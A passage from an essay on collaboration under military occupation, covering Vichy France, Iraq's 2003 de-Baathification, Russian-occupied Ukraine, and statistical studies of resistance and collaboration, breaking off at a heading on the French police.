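In *The Banality of Judgment*, the political scientist Hollander describes interviewing Maurice Papon, a Vichy official whom a French court convicted of helping to deport about 1,500 Jews from the Bordeaux region. Papon claimed to have softened the occupation by staying in office. Hollander tested this claim by comparing occupied countries. He found that more Jews survived where senior native officials stayed and collaborated, and fewer where Germany installed its own staff or obedient appointees. Some officials cared about the victims. Others were careless with work they did for a foreigner, took bribes from Jews they could have deported, or thought they would lose support if they gave up their own citizens.

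The pattern is real but is weak evidence about cause. Hollander's *Hegemony and the Holocaust* compares eight countries, so one or two doubtful cases could change the result. Belgium is an awkward case because its government had fled, yet its death rate was about half the Dutch rate. Germany also tended to leave a government in place where it mainly wanted goods and quiet, and it might have deported fewer people from such countries under any form of rule.

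Vichy's conduct in the late summer of 1942 shows that a surviving government could obstruct deportations, but could also carry them out where the occupier was unable to. Within a few weeks, Vichy delivered Jews from the unoccupied zone and then halted the large-scale arrests. The Danish cabinet only ever obstructed deportations. Even so, Hollander points out that Germany kept collaborating governments in office because they served it well in other respects. Denmark protected its Jews but also supplied Germany with food, which helped sustain a state that was killing Jews elsewhere.

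### Iraq's administration in 2003

The United States kept most of Japan's civil service in 1945, but in Iraq it soon dismissed much of the state's leadership. Within two weeks of reaching Baghdad, Paul Bremer, who headed the American-led occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority, signed the two orders that did this.

Order No. 1, of 16 May 2003, removed everyone in the four senior ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment and banned them from returning. It also barred ordinary full members of the party from the top three layers of management in every ministry, state company, university and hospital, though Bremer could grant exceptions. Order No. 2, a week later, dissolved the army, navy and air force, the defence and information ministries and the intelligence services. It treated officers ranked colonel or above as senior Baathists unless they could prove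 otherwise, and so denied them the payments due to other soldiers.

Nobody kept a reliable count of the civilians who lost their jobs. Bremer's staff expected about 20,000. Later estimates run from 30,000 to 100,000 and include many thousands of schoolteachers, who had often joined the party to get or keep a post. The armed forces had nearly 400,000 men on paper.

Critics blame the orders for much of what followed. The ministries lost experienced managers, and Sunni Arabs saw the dismissals as punishment of their whole community. Trained officers without an income had a motive to join the insurgency, and some did. Steve Clemons, in The Washington Note's *Hans Baerwald and the Purge of Japanese Leaders*, argues that the Americans understood Japan's institutions far better than Iraq's and threw out talent they could quickly have redirected.

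Bremer argues that there was no army left to dissolve, because the soldiers had gone home in April and looters had stripped the barracks. He says the mostly Shia conscripts would not have come back to serve under Sunni officers, and that Shia and Kurdish leaders would have turned against the occupation if it had recalled Saddam's army. His critics reply that American officers were already discussing a recall with Iraqi commanders and that more than 100,000 former soldiers had registered for emergency payments. Bremer is probably right that the old units no longer existed, but that does not explain why he cut off their members' pay. In June, after angry demonstrations, the occupation government agreed to pay most of them a monthly stipend.

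Japan's army was abolished too, so abolition alone cannot explain the difference. *America's Role in Nation-Building*, a RAND history, reports that MacArthur let the Japanese army and navy ministries, renamed the First and Second Demobilization Ministries, disband their own forces under American supervision. Japanese soldiers went home on their own emperor's orders and through their own offices, while Iraqi soldiers learned from a foreign administrator that they had no jobs.

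Different groups also carried out the two purges, and each shaped its purge to suit its own interests. In Japan, officials screened their own colleagues and removed few of them. In Iraq, Bremer handed the programme to the Iraqi Governing Council in late 2003, where Ahmed Chalabi, a returned exile and an enemy of the Baath Party, applied it more harshly than the Americans had intended. Bremer later called the handover a mistake.

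The comparison with Japan is weak evidence of what would have happened in Iraq if the Americans had kept its administration. Japan's government was still working when it surrendered, with a cabinet, a parliament and an emperor whom most people obeyed. Iraq's leaders fled, and looters gutted most of the ministry buildings in Baghdad before Bremer arrived. Iraq also had armed groups competing for power and neighbours with an interest in the outcome. Bremer's orders made a shortage of experienced officials worse, but it is impossible to say how much calmer the country would have been without those orders.

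### Russian rule in occupied Ukraine since 2022

Bremer turned away people who might have served him, whereas Russia wanted local officials in southern Ukraine to cooperate and most of the elected ones refused. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *In Southern Ukraine, Russian Occupation Policy Takes Shape (Part Three)*, the great majority of the mayors elected in the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions in 2020 had refused any political cooperation by April 2022, and Russia had forced several out.

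*Become mayor or we will break your legs* (Petruniok 2025), a report for the Ukrainian human rights centre ZMINA, examines 133 cases in which Russian forces persecuted local officials. It draws on interviews with victims and witnesses and on published accounts. For the first few weeks the Russians mostly left mayors alone, but from the middle of March they pressed them to keep working under the Russian flag. One early test was to ask a village head to hand out Russian food aid. This was hard to refuse on humanitarian grounds, and refusals identified officials who would not cooperate. Arrest often came next. In more than 35 percent of the cases, captors tried to persuade the detained official to cooperate, and 47 cases involved reported violence.

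The security officers knew little about the government they were trying to take over. Ivan Malieiev, head of the resort village of Kyrylivka on the Sea of Azov, recalled that two interrogators mistook him for the head of a district. He spent about two hours explaining to them how the village drew up its budget.

Russia appointed whomever it could find when a village head would not serve. In Hornostaivka, in the Kherson region, soldiers detained the head on 3 August 2022 and held him for 143 days. Five appointees ran the district administration there over the next fourteen months. The first was an outsider, who disappeared in November. The second was an electrician who had served a sentence for murder and rape. Two Russian citizens followed, and then the former director of a bus station.

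Petruniok's figures cannot show what share of officials refused, because he collected cases of persecution and left out people whom Ukraine was investigating for treason or collaboration. Officials who agreed quickly would hardly appear. The figures for teachers come closer to measuring this share. In Izium, which Russia held for about five months in 2022, a local education official told The Christian Science Monitor that about 20 percent of some 600 teachers had accepted offers of retraining in Russia. The mayor of Melitopol said that about 90 percent of education workers there had refused to collaborate, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. Both numbers come from Ukrainian officials who had reason to stress loyalty, and more teachers may have given in later. Even if the true share who cooperated was twice as high, Russia could not have staffed the schools with local people.

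Russia had found it much easier to keep local officials in Crimea in 2014. The Institute of Central Europe (2025), a Polish research centre, contrasts the smooth takeover of Crimea's education offices, where former Ukrainian officials stayed on, with Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, where Russia had to build an administration from scratch and send in officials from its own regions. Locals call them Varangians, after the Vikings who ruled medieval Kyiv. The comparison is unusually close because the occupier and the occupied state were the same, but conditions had changed a lot in eight years. Russia took Crimea almost without fighting, whereas in 2022 Ukraine's army fought back, and it retook the city of Kherson that November. A reform had also given local councils more power and their leaders more public trust.

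Ukraine made cooperation dangerous as well. In March 2022 its parliament outlawed holding office in an occupation administration, running schools for it or doing business with it, with penalties up to life imprisonment in the most serious cases. One village head told Petruniok that he had read the law aloud to his staff and left each of them to decide, and that three days later he was in detention. Ukrainian mayors had little guidance beyond this law, whereas the Dutch and Belgian secretaries-general had instructions in 1940 to stay and work with the occupier. *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine*, from the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies (SCEEUS), reports that human rights groups consider the law too broad, because a firefighter who keeps putting out fires can count as a collaborator. Resistance groups have also assassinated collaborators in Melitopol.

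Russia has brought its own people into the occupied parts of Ukraine. Russian teachers who move there receive two million roubles, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported by UNN. Russia has also paired occupied districts with Russian regions, an arrangement the New Lines Institute (2026) describes as long-term patronage. In the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that Russia has controlled since 2014, the share of Russian citizens in executive bodies rose from 3 percent to 35 percent by 2026, according to a study by the news outlet Realnaya Gazeta that the Ukraine Media Center (2026) presented. Russia initially found plenty of willing locals there, so a shortage of collaborators cannot be the whole reason for replacing them. It has annexed these regions and intends to govern them like any other part of Russia. SCEEUS finds that Russian rule became more centralised in 2025, with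 less room for local compromise.

Russia needed time to replace local officials. In an interview summarised by Euromaidan Press, the researcher Serhii Danylov says Russia expected to consolidate its hold on Zaporizhzhia and Kherson in nine months but needed three and a half years, along with systematic violence, informers and officials from Russia. Few occupiers could have done this. Russia borders the territory, most people there understand Russian, and its officials could take over an administration with the same Soviet origins as their own. Germany had no comparable reserve of administrators who spoke Dutch and could run town halls in the Netherlands.

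## The natural experiment at the Vichy demarcation line

Governing through natives lets an occupier use fewer of its own staff. It might also reduce resistance, because people may be less willing to derail trains in a district that their own government runs. Until 1943, Denmark, which kept its cabinet, had far less resistance than Poland, which lost its government. But Germany probably let the Danes keep their cabinet partly because it expected little trouble from them, so this comparison, like the ones about Jewish survival, is weak evidence of cause.

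The same problem affects comparisons inside a single country. In eastern Congo, according to the working paper *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, armed groups leave more of the governing to village chiefs where the chiefs are powerful relative to the group. If villages governed by chiefs were calmer, the reason might only be that strong chiefs keep villages calm, whoever rules above them. A fair test needs places where the choice of who governed did not depend on how much resistance the occupier expected. *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule* (Ferwerda and Miller 2014) argued that the demarcation line of 1940 had created such places in central France.

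### Comparing villages on either side of the line

Their method, regression discontinuity, is easiest to see in a school that gives a scholarship to every pupil who scores at least 60 on a test. Pupils who score 59 and 60 are very similar, so if those with 60 later earn noticeably more, the scholarship is the likely reason. At a border, distance replaces the test score. The researcher plots sabotage against distance from the border, fits a trend on each side and measures the jump where the two trends meet. The jump is the effect of the border only if nothing else that affects sabotage changes abruptly there.

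The researcher must also choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the border to look. The places nearest the border are the most alike, but there are few of them. Widening the band makes the estimate steadier but adds places that may differ for other reasons. Stommes, Aronow and Sævje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, collected 45 studies of this kind from three leading political science journals. Most of those they could reanalyse had too little data to detect anything but large effects, and the published results bunched just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. They concluded that many of the published effects may be exaggerated.

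Ferwerda and Miller studied communes, the smallest French municipalities, in four départements that the line crossed: Charente, Vienne, Cher and Saône-et-Loire. They argued that the line's exact local course was arbitrary, so a commune just inside the German zone should have been much like one just outside it. They counted both acts of sabotage and armed attacks on Germans and their collaborators. They compared communes within a set distance of the line and repeated the tests at several distances, mostly between 10 and 25 kilometres.

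Ferwerda and Miller concluded that leaving authority to Vichy had significantly lowered resistance. In their data, communes within 10 kilometres of the line averaged about 1.0 act of sabotage on the German side and 0.4 on the Vichy side. They attributed the difference to co-optation. French groups given a share in governing were less likely to resist, while violent resistance was higher in areas dominated by groups the regime had shut out. Given Vichy's politics, the right would have resisted less than the left.

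### The railways

In *Lines of Demarcation*, Kocher and Monteiro (2016) objected that the line was not arbitrary. They quote a retired German general's history of the armistice, which describes a meeting between Hitler and his senior commanders three days before the French and German delegations met. Hitler set out seven guidelines, only one of which concerned the shape of the occupied zone. General Alfred Jodl drew the line on a map and took care to keep two connections on the German side, one running across central France from Belfort through Le Creusot and Bourges to Nantes, and the other from Tours through Bordeaux to the Spanish border. Newspapers reported at the time that the boundary would lie about 20 kilometres east of the Paris-Bordeaux railway.

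These were double-track main lines, which Germany used to move troops and the resistance had good reason to attack. Only 17 percent of the communes in the four départements had such a line, but those communes had 78 percent of the sabotage. The table combines Ferwerda and Miller's own sabotage counts with Kocher and Monteiro's record of where the main lines ran. It leaves out communes that the demarcation line cut in two. The number of communes with a main line and the overall averages are reconstructed from Kocher and Monteiro's published averages and test statistics.

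| Distance from the line | Zone | Communes | Share with a main line | Sabotage per commune | With a main line | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | German | 55 | 40% | 1.51 | 3.41 | 0.24 |
| Up to 5 km | Vichy | 48 | 19% | 0.46 | 2.33 | 0.03 |
| Up to 10 km | German | 159 | 33% | 1.02 | 2.81 | 0.12 |
| Up to 10 km | Vichy | 149 | 12% | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.09 |
| Up to 20 km | German | 372 | 28% | 0.80 | 2.57 | 0.10 |
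| Up to 20 km | Vichy | 338 | 10% | 0.41 | 2.76 | 0.15 |

Within 10 kilometres of the demarcation line, communes with a main railway line had nearly the same amount of sabotage in both zones, and so did communes without one. The German side had a higher average mainly because more of its communes had a main line. If main lines had been equally common on the Vichy side, and nothing else had changed, its average would have been about 0.93 instead of 0.40. Within 20 kilometres, the same adjustment makes the Vichy side's average slightly higher than the German side's.

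In the 5-kilometre band, the railways account for only about half the gap. But only nine communes on the Vichy side of that band had a main line, and neither of the remaining differences is statistically significant. The method should work best close to the border, but the data are thinnest there. The records usually name the commune where an attack took place but not the exact location, so Ferwerda and Miller had to drop every commune that the line cut through. That removed 106 of the 119 communes within two and a half kilometres of the line.

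The results for fighting are weaker still. Railways predict attacks on people less well than they predict sabotage, as one would expect, but the difference between the zones was also smaller. Kocher and Monteiro compared the zones eight times, at different distances and with and without a main railway line. There was more fighting on the German side in only two comparisons, and none of the differences was significant. They counted some events as fighting that Ferwerda and Miller had left out, so the two sets of figures do not match exactly.

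### When the attacks took place

Most of the attacks also came too late to support the original argument. Of 686 acts of sabotage with complete dates, only 32 took place before Germany abolished the line as a barrier in early 1943, and more than half of all the recorded events followed the Normandy landings of June 1944. By then German troops had long occupied the south as well. A group from a village on the old Vichy side could walk a few kilometres and blow up a main railway line on the other side, and the attack would be recorded in the German zone.

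Kocher and Monteiro see much of this violence as part of a campaign, which the Allies helped coordinate, to stop German reinforcements from reaching Normandy. A French general who assessed the railway plan reported that 200 trains stood idle in the Charente and the Vienne on 21 June 1944 for lack of locomotives. Saboteurs trying to stop those trains had to work along the main lines, whoever governed the area.

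### Ferwerda and Miller's reply

In July 2015 Ferwerda and Miller answered an early version of this critique in a working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*. By Kocher and Monteiro's account, Ferwerda and Miller accepted that the Germans had wanted to keep the railway to Bordeaux but doubted that the connection across central France was a railway, since the German word could also mean a road. They pointed out that local commanders and the armistice commission had moved the boundary in places for various reasons, and that in the Charente and the Vienne the Bordeaux railway ran about 20 kilometres from the demarcation line, too far away to affect their narrower comparisons.

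Kocher and Monteiro agree that railways were not the only influence on the boundary. But every town named on the central route was on the main railway network, and the known adjustments moved the boundary by a few kilometres without putting a strategic railway in the other zone. The distance of the Bordeaux railway matters less than it seems, because more than three quarters of the sabotage took place in the other two départements, Cher and Saône-et-Loire, where a main railway ran close to the boundary. Even if the boundary had ended up beside the railways by accident, the comparison would still have been between places with very different targets for sabotage.

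In their reply, Ferwerda and Miller also tested railway sabotage alone, adjusted for the length of track in each commune, and still found more of it in the German zone. They counted a kilometre of double track as two kilometres of single track. Kocher and Monteiro object that this treats a branch line between two small places in the Vienne as half as important as the route from Germany to the Atlantic. Single-track lines were common in both zones, so including them hides how unevenly the valuable targets were distributed. When Ferwerda and Miller instead divided the attacks by kilometres of multiple-track line, they found no significant difference between the zones at any bandwidth.

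Ferwerda and Miller also argued that resistance groups were local, and that even in 1944 those in Saône-et-Loire organised themselves differently on each side of the old line. That is plausible, but local groups also attack the most useful target within reach. To defend the original finding, Ferwerda and Miller would have to show that groups on the Vichy side were unwilling to cross the line even when it no longer stopped them.

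Adjusting for railways does not solve the problem either, because the places they connect differ from others in more than rail access. The region's main road ran beside the Bordeaux line, linking Châtellerault, Poitiers and Angoulême, and the Vichy part of those départements had no city of similar size. Le Creusot, near the central line, had France's most important munitions factories, which Hitler also wanted to keep. A natural experiment is appealing because researchers do not have to list and measure every such difference. In *Lines of Demarcation*, Kocher and Monteiro conclude more generally that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research showing that assignment was by chance.

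### What is left of the finding

Nobody disputes that there was more sabotage on the German side of the line, but the evidence does not show that German rule caused the difference. The critique is strong enough that the study should not count as evidence that native government calms a population.

It does not show that native government has no effect. Within 10 kilometres of the demarcation line, the difference between the zones for communes with a main line is 0.2 acts of sabotage, with a margin of error of more than two in either direction, so a fairly large effect could have gone undetected. French officials also ran daily life in both zones. Even a perfect experiment would therefore have measured only the effect of adding close German supervision to a French administration, not what would have happened if Germany had governed French villages without French officials.

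Co-optation may still partly explain who resisted. *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* describes a larger project in which Monteiro and Kocher had several dozen assistants read about 160,000 file cards that French historians had compiled on the occupation. Their preliminary finding is that both German repression and French resistance depended on how many political extremists, of the left and right, lived in a place. This fits Ferwerda and Miller's claim that the people shut out of power were the ones who fought. But Vichy persecuted the left in both zones, so the pattern gives no reason to expect a jump in resistance at the line.

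*Allies of the Weak* (Nalewajko, 2025) finds that places in France with more resisters had fewer Holocaust victims, partly because resisters used the skills they had learned in fighting the occupier to help Jews. To test whether resistance caused the difference, Nalewajko uses local deaths in the First World War, which she treats as random and which raised enlistment in the resistance a generation later. This method is weaker if the earlier war also affected rescue in other ways, as it could have. It certainly had other political effects, since *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret, Grosjean and colleagues, 2023) finds more collaborators in towns whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun. If Nalewajko is right, an occupier that reduced resistance in a district by ruling through native officials would also have made the district more dangerous for Jews hiding there.

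### Annexed provinces in northern Italy

North-eastern Italy had a cleaner border than the Vichy demarcation line from September 1943, with a sharper contrast in who governed each side. Italy had just surrendered to the Allies, and Germany had occupied the north and centre of the country. In most of the north, Germany set up an Italian fascist state under Mussolini, which ran the civil administration while German commanders controlled military operations. Germany effectively annexed two frontier areas, called operational zones. Their governors, who answered directly to Hitler, replaced Italian officials with Austrians and Germans, set up their own courts and took control of the police.

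*The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2024) compares municipalities on either side of this border. It makes a better case than the French study could that chance decided which side a municipality fell on. Germany took the province of Udine for a mountain pass at its northern end, and the province of Belluno to close the gap between the two zones. The comparison takes place at their southern edges, which were old provincial boundaries of little importance. The border had never been a front line, and the Allies liberated both sides in the last days of the war. Municipalities on the two sides had voted alike before fascism, and surnames in tax records show no sudden change at the border in the share of Germans or Slavs.

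Annexation made life more dangerous. Annexed municipalities had more political deportees, by over three quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much municipalities normally differ), and more violent incidents led by German forces, by 1.4 standard deviations. Yet Cannella and colleagues found no difference in partisan activity. If losing native government provokes resistance, partisan activity should have been higher in the annexed municipalities, where Germany had pushed Italian officials aside and was treating people more harshly.

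That result has several limitations. Cannella and colleagues measure partisan activity by whether a municipality had a partisan brigade and how far away the nearest one was, so they would miss any increase in how often a brigade attacked. Mussolini's state was also a poor example of native government, since many Italians saw it as a German puppet. In the annexed area, Germany deployed units known for their cruelty, including the staff of Odilo Globocnik, who had helped to organise the murder of more than 1.7 million Jews in Poland. Cannella and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these units from those of annexation itself.

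The political effects lasted for decades. Between 1946 and 1987, the communists and neo-fascists together won up to 4.3 percentage points more of the vote in the formerly annexed municipalities, mostly at the expense of the Christian Democrats, who governed Italy throughout. In a 1978 referendum, support for repealing a law that gave the police wide powers was 3.8 points higher there. A 1968 survey found that people in these provinces trusted politicians less and were more likely to think officials dishonest. They were no more hostile to foreigners than other Italians were, although the officials who had mistreated them were mostly German and Austrian.

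## Who collaborated and why

Comparing districts can show where more people resisted or survived, but not why one mayor stayed in office and another resigned. Historians look for motives in trial records, membership lists, intelligence files, memoirs and diaries. These sources contain far more about conspicuous collaborators than about ordinary officials.

### Trials, lists and diaries

Trial records are full of motives for collaboration because defendants had to explain themselves. A man facing prison in 1945 had every reason to plead that he had obeyed the law, feared reprisals or quietly helped the resistance, whether or not it was true. The courts also asked narrow questions. According to EBSCO, the central issue at Pétain's trial was whether he had betrayed France, rather than his complicity in Nazi crimes. When the police chief René Bousquet came before the High Court in 1949, the judges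 paid little attention to the round-ups of Jews. They sentenced him to five years' loss of civic rights and lifted the sentence at once because he had also helped the resistance.

Few ordinary officials went on trial. *Pétain's Gift*, in the Dublin Review of Books, explains that de Gaulle wanted a limited purge that mostly spared the lower ranks of the bureaucracy, because France could not do without them. The harshest punishments often went to propagandists, because prosecutors could use their broadcasts and articles as evidence. They had much less evidence against a clerk who had typed a list of addresses.

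Membership lists are less distorted by hindsight, but they record only people who joined an organization. A clerk could have helped the Germans every working day for four years without appearing on any list.

Diaries and letters are useful evidence because their writers did not yet know who would win. La Vie des idées (2026) reviews a history of the Vichy dictatorship, directed by Laurent Joly, that relies on wartime testimony historians had hardly used. Vichy's censors also estimated public opinion from some 300,000 letters a week. They judged that 20 to 30 percent of the population still supported state collaboration after the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, and that support for Pétain was higher. People who suspected that a censor would open their letters may have written what they thought he wanted to read.

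### Officials who stayed in post

Volunteers were a small minority. A French intelligence file from the end of the war lists 95,314 suspected collaborators, about one for every 420 people in France. The regular police alone had roughly as many men, and most of them had kept their prewar jobs.

Duty and habit kept many officials at work. In 1937 the Dutch government had secretly instructed its officials to stay in post under an occupation for as long as their work helped the population more than the enemy. Each official had to judge that balance for himself, and the easiest course was to go on doing his job well. Jacob Lentz, who ran the inspectorate of the Dutch population registers, took great pride in his work, and his skill made him more useful to the Germans than a less capable but convinced Nazi would have been. Before the invasion he had designed an identity card, which his government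 rejected because it thought such cards treated citizens as potential criminals. The Germans accepted it, and the resistance found the card he produced for them very hard to forge.

Other officials said they were preventing something worse. Karel Frederiks, the Dutch secretary-general for the interior, made this case in his 1945 memoir. He had persuaded the Germans to exempt a list of Jews from deportation. His list and a similar one from the education ministry protected nearly 700 people, most of whom survived the war. Over the same period, the Germans deported more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, while Frederiks encouraged mayors to remain at their posts. His memoir is good evidence of how he justified himself, but a man in his position would naturally remember the exemptions more readily than the work his department did for the Germans.

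A related argument was that resigning would hand the office to a local fascist. In October 1940 the Germans required Dutch public servants to declare whether they had Jewish ancestry. The judges of the Dutch Supreme Court voted twelve to five to sign the declaration. The Germans removed the court's president, Lodewijk Visser, who was Jewish, and his colleagues did not protest publicly. Judges who stayed could say that they were keeping Nazis off the bench, yet in 1941 the Germans made a sympathiser, Johannes van Loon, president of the court. The argument had some merit, since replacements could be much worse, but it gave officials no point at which to leave, because the likely successor was a fascist at every stage.

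Economic dependence also led employers to cooperate. Belgium had to import food and produce goods to pay for it. Alexandre Galopin, head of Belgium's largest holding company, worked out a rule with other bankers and industrialists that firms could produce for Germany to keep people fed and employed, but should not make weapons. The rule was hard to apply to steel and coal, which German factories could use to make weapons. Galopin did not admire the occupier, and Flemish Nazis murdered him in February 1944.

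Fear as a motive is easiest to see in what happened to people who refused. In March 1943 Dirk Boonstra, a police commander in the Dutch village of Grootegast, and his men refused orders to arrest Jews. The Germans sent the policemen to the concentration camp at Vught. Every policeman who heard of it learned that he could be sent to a camp for refusing. It is much harder to tell how many people obeyed because of such threats, since policemen who were afraid made the same arrests as those who were willing.

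In the summer of 1940 many people also thought the war was over. Hendrikus Colijn, a former Dutch prime minister and a conservative Protestant, published a pamphlet that June arguing that Germany would lead the continent unless a miracle happened, and that the Dutch had to adapt. The pamphlet is better evidence of this belief than any postwar statement because he wrote it before the outcome was known and risked embarrassment if he was wrong. Colijn soon changed his mind and tried to organise political opposition. The Germans arrested him in 1941, and he died in their custody. A mayor who shared his initial view would have spent those first months making decisions on the assumption that Germany had won.

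### The volunteers

People who believed in the German cause had often been shut out of prewar politics. Jacques Doriot was a leading French communist until his party expelled him in 1934. Two years later he founded the French Popular Party (PPF), which moved towards fascism, and after Germany invaded the Soviet Union he fought on the eastern front in a legion of French volunteers. He hated his old party so much that he would have been useful to the Germans even if he had never read any Nazi doctrine.

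Old quarrels within France could matter more than any view of Germany. Charles Maurras, a royalist writer, had been hostile to Germany all his life, but he supported Pétain because Pétain had ended the Republic. He spent the occupation fighting people he had opposed for almost half a century. When a court in Lyon sentenced him to life imprisonment in January 1945, he shouted that it was the revenge of Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer whom the army had wrongly convicted of spying for Germany in 1894. The fight over Dreyfus's innocence had split France for years.

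Other volunteers worked for money. Wim Henneicke helped lead the squad of Dutch Nazis that hunted Jews in Amsterdam for bounties, which began at 7.50 guilders per person. The men were already Nazis, so it is impossible to say how many Jews they would have caught without pay. Others collaborated to advance their careers. Maurice Papon became secretary-general of the Bordeaux prefecture in 1942, when he was 31, a good post for a man of his age. He later became prefect of police in Paris and then a government minister before his wartime role became public.

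The career of Joseph Darnand, leader of the Milice, is harder to explain by any one of these motives. He fought at Verdun in 1916, and Pétain personally gave him a medal two years later. Between the wars he was active in right-wing veterans' groups. In 1940 he won more decorations fighting the Germans, escaped from a prison camp and swore revenge on the Nazis. He was still making overtures to the resistance in 1943, yet he swore loyalty to Hitler and ended the war in Germany in a Waffen-SS uniform. Two days before his execution he wrote to de Gaulle that the "only mistake" of the men of the Milice was "to have been faithful to a great soldier."

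Darnand was pleading for his men, so the letter is as suspect as any defendant's statement. But one group of economists has tried to test his explanation across all of France.

### The regiments that served under Pétain

In *Heroes and Villains*, the economists Julia Cagé, Anna Dagorret, Pauline Grosjean and Saumitra Jha asked whether towns whose soldiers had served under Pétain at Verdun later produced more collaborators. In 1914 most infantry regiments recruited from a particular district, so the economists could link each of about 35,000 municipalities to one or more regiments. At Verdun, Pétain had regiments relieved after a few days at the front, before losses destroyed them. The comparison works because the commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, chose which regiments went with the coming Somme offensive in mind, not anyone's politics.

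Pétain commanded directly at Verdun only from 26 February to 1 May 1916. By then 92 of the 173 line regiments (53 percent) had served there. The rest came under his successors or not at all. Whether a town's men fought at Verdun under Pétain therefore depended largely on timing. Towns whose men served under him there had voted like the other towns in 1914, and they lost similar shares of their men over the whole war.

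The measure of collaboration is the file of 95,314 names. It runs to 2,106 pages, and its own heading describes the people in it as suspects who needed a thorough investigation. For about four fifths of the entries, the file gives the kind of collaboration. The largest groups it records are:

| Group | Names |
|---|---|
| National Popular Rally (RNP), a fascist party | 17,968 |
| Milice | 15,404 |
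| French Popular Party (PPF) | 9,403 |
| People working for the Gestapo | 5,274 |
| People working for German intelligence | 3,092 |
| Economic collaborators | 1,550 |

After allowing for prewar votes, population and war deaths, the economists found 7 percent more collaborators per head in the towns of Pétain's regiments than in other towns of the same département. The margin of error puts the increase between about 3 and 11 percent. They found no such increase in towns whose regiments fought at Verdun only under later generals, or in towns whose regiments had served under Pétain elsewhere before Verdun. Nor did they find one in towns whose regiments had served under Ferdinand Foch, the other great French hero of the war, who died in 1929 and so never called for collaboration.

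Cagé and colleagues conclude that the rise in collaboration required both Pétain and the veterans of Verdun. Pétain, whose patriotism was hard to question, gave collaboration his authority, and the veterans, who shared in that authority, carried his message into their own towns. Cagé and colleagues argue that the message spread well beyond the veterans, because the increase was about as large among women and among men born too late for the First World War. The increase was also similar for party members, paramilitaries, people working for the Germans and economic collaborators, so money is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

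The towns' votes also support this theory. In April 1936, between the two rounds of a national election, Pétain gave a newspaper interview attacking communism. The published article reports that the towns of his regiments then swung seven percentage points from left to right within a week, but also that their vote for the left was already 11 percent lower in 1919. The theory has trouble explaining that early gap, because few voters can have known Pétain's politics in 1919. Some other difference between the towns could be responsible.

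French historians attacked the study while it was still a working paper, and the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in a 2024 blog post that borrowed the study's title, *Heroes and Villains*. One objection is that the army had mixed up its regiments by 1916. The historians looked at recruits from the town of Châteauroux in the class of 1914 who had died by the end of 1916, and found that only 10 percent were serving in the town's own regiment when they died. The economists replied that mixing should weaken the link, so the true effect must be larger than the one they measured. Gelman accepts that this holds on average if the mixing was random. But a weaker signal is also harder to distinguish from chance or from other differences between regions.

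The list itself raises more serious doubts. The economists say army intelligence compiled it in 1944 and 1945 under Colonel Paul Paillole, partly from papers his agents had seized from collaborationist parties. The historians reply that Paillole left his post in late 1944 and that nobody knows who drew up the list. It names 9,403 of the estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members of Doriot's party. The average municipality had only 2.4 names on it. If the compilers had better records for some regions than for others, a town could have more names on the list without having had more collaborators.

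The explanation also changed between versions. A May 2020 draft of *Heroes and Villains* put the effect at 5 percent and reported that it came from collaborators who were themselves veterans. It also reported a stronger effect where regiments had served longest under Pétain, even before Verdun. In the December version, the effect was 7 percent and about equal for veterans and non-veterans, and earlier service under Pétain made no difference. These later findings are the main support for the idea that heroes changed their neighbours' values. Researchers often revise their results as they improve their data, but these findings reversed the earlier ones within seven months, so they need confirmation from another source.

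Even taken at face value, the effect is small. About 61 percent of the listed collaborators came from the towns of Pétain's regiments, so without the extra 7 percent the list would have been roughly 4 percent shorter. Cagé and colleagues rightly point out that this does not measure Pétain's total influence, since people in every town heard his speeches and a comparison between towns misses whatever affected all of them equally. Service at Verdun also did not determine which side a man chose, since de Gaulle had fought there under Pétain too. The towns of Pétain's regiments produced 8 percent fewer of the civilian resistance fighters of 1943 and 1944, but more members of the early intelligence and escape networks.

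The study is evidence that a trusted leader can make collaboration acceptable to people who would otherwise have found it shameful. However, its list covers people who joined parties, militias or German services, and has almost nothing on the officials who kept the trains, registers and police stations running. Pétain's reputation may have reassured those officials too, but they were also under orders from his government, whether or not they admired him.

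### How mayors were drawn in

Most officials came to collaborate gradually, without ever facing a single decision to do so. Peter Romijn and Nico Wouters, historians who have studied wartime mayors in the Netherlands and Belgium, describe a series of demands, each resembling one the mayor had already accepted.

A Dutch mayor's first test was the declaration of ancestry in October 1940. It was only a form, and nearly everyone signed it. In November the Germans used the answers to suspend Jewish public servants, and the mayor had to tell his own staff. From January 1941 Jews had to register at the town hall, where clerks recorded their details as routinely as a change of address. That spring officials in Amsterdam drew a dot map showing how many Jews lived in each part of the city. In 1942 local policemen began arresting Jews at their registered addresses. By then, a mayor who objected to the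 arrests had already supplied nearly everything the police needed to make them.

In the early stages, lawyers advising the Belgian ministries distinguished between taking an active part in anti-Jewish measures, which was forbidden, and passively carrying out German orders, which was allowed. This distinction let officials do the work while regarding the decision as someone else's, and on that basis town halls across Belgium opened registers of Jews at the end of 1940.

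Some mayors complied with early orders but refused later ones. In June 1942 the Germans asked the town halls to hand out yellow stars. The mayors of greater Brussels, led by Jules Coelst, refused because they said the measure offended human dignity. Antwerp, under the Catholic mayor Leo Delwaide, distributed the stars. That August the Germans ordered Antwerp's police to make arrests, and the police seized 1,243 Jews in one night. Both cities had compiled registers of Jews, so Brussels's refusal shows that early cooperation did not make later cooperation inevitable.

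Romijn describes Dutch mayors as staying in office because they thought it the lesser evil. They feared that the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party, would take over the town hall if they left, and in hundreds of places it did. The Dutch still say "mayor in wartime" for somebody who stays in a compromised post to limit the damage. An ordinary mayor could delay an order, warn a family or share out food more fairly than an NSB mayor would. But Croes and Tammes's comparison of Dutch towns suggests that his staying made little difference for Jews.

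### The French police

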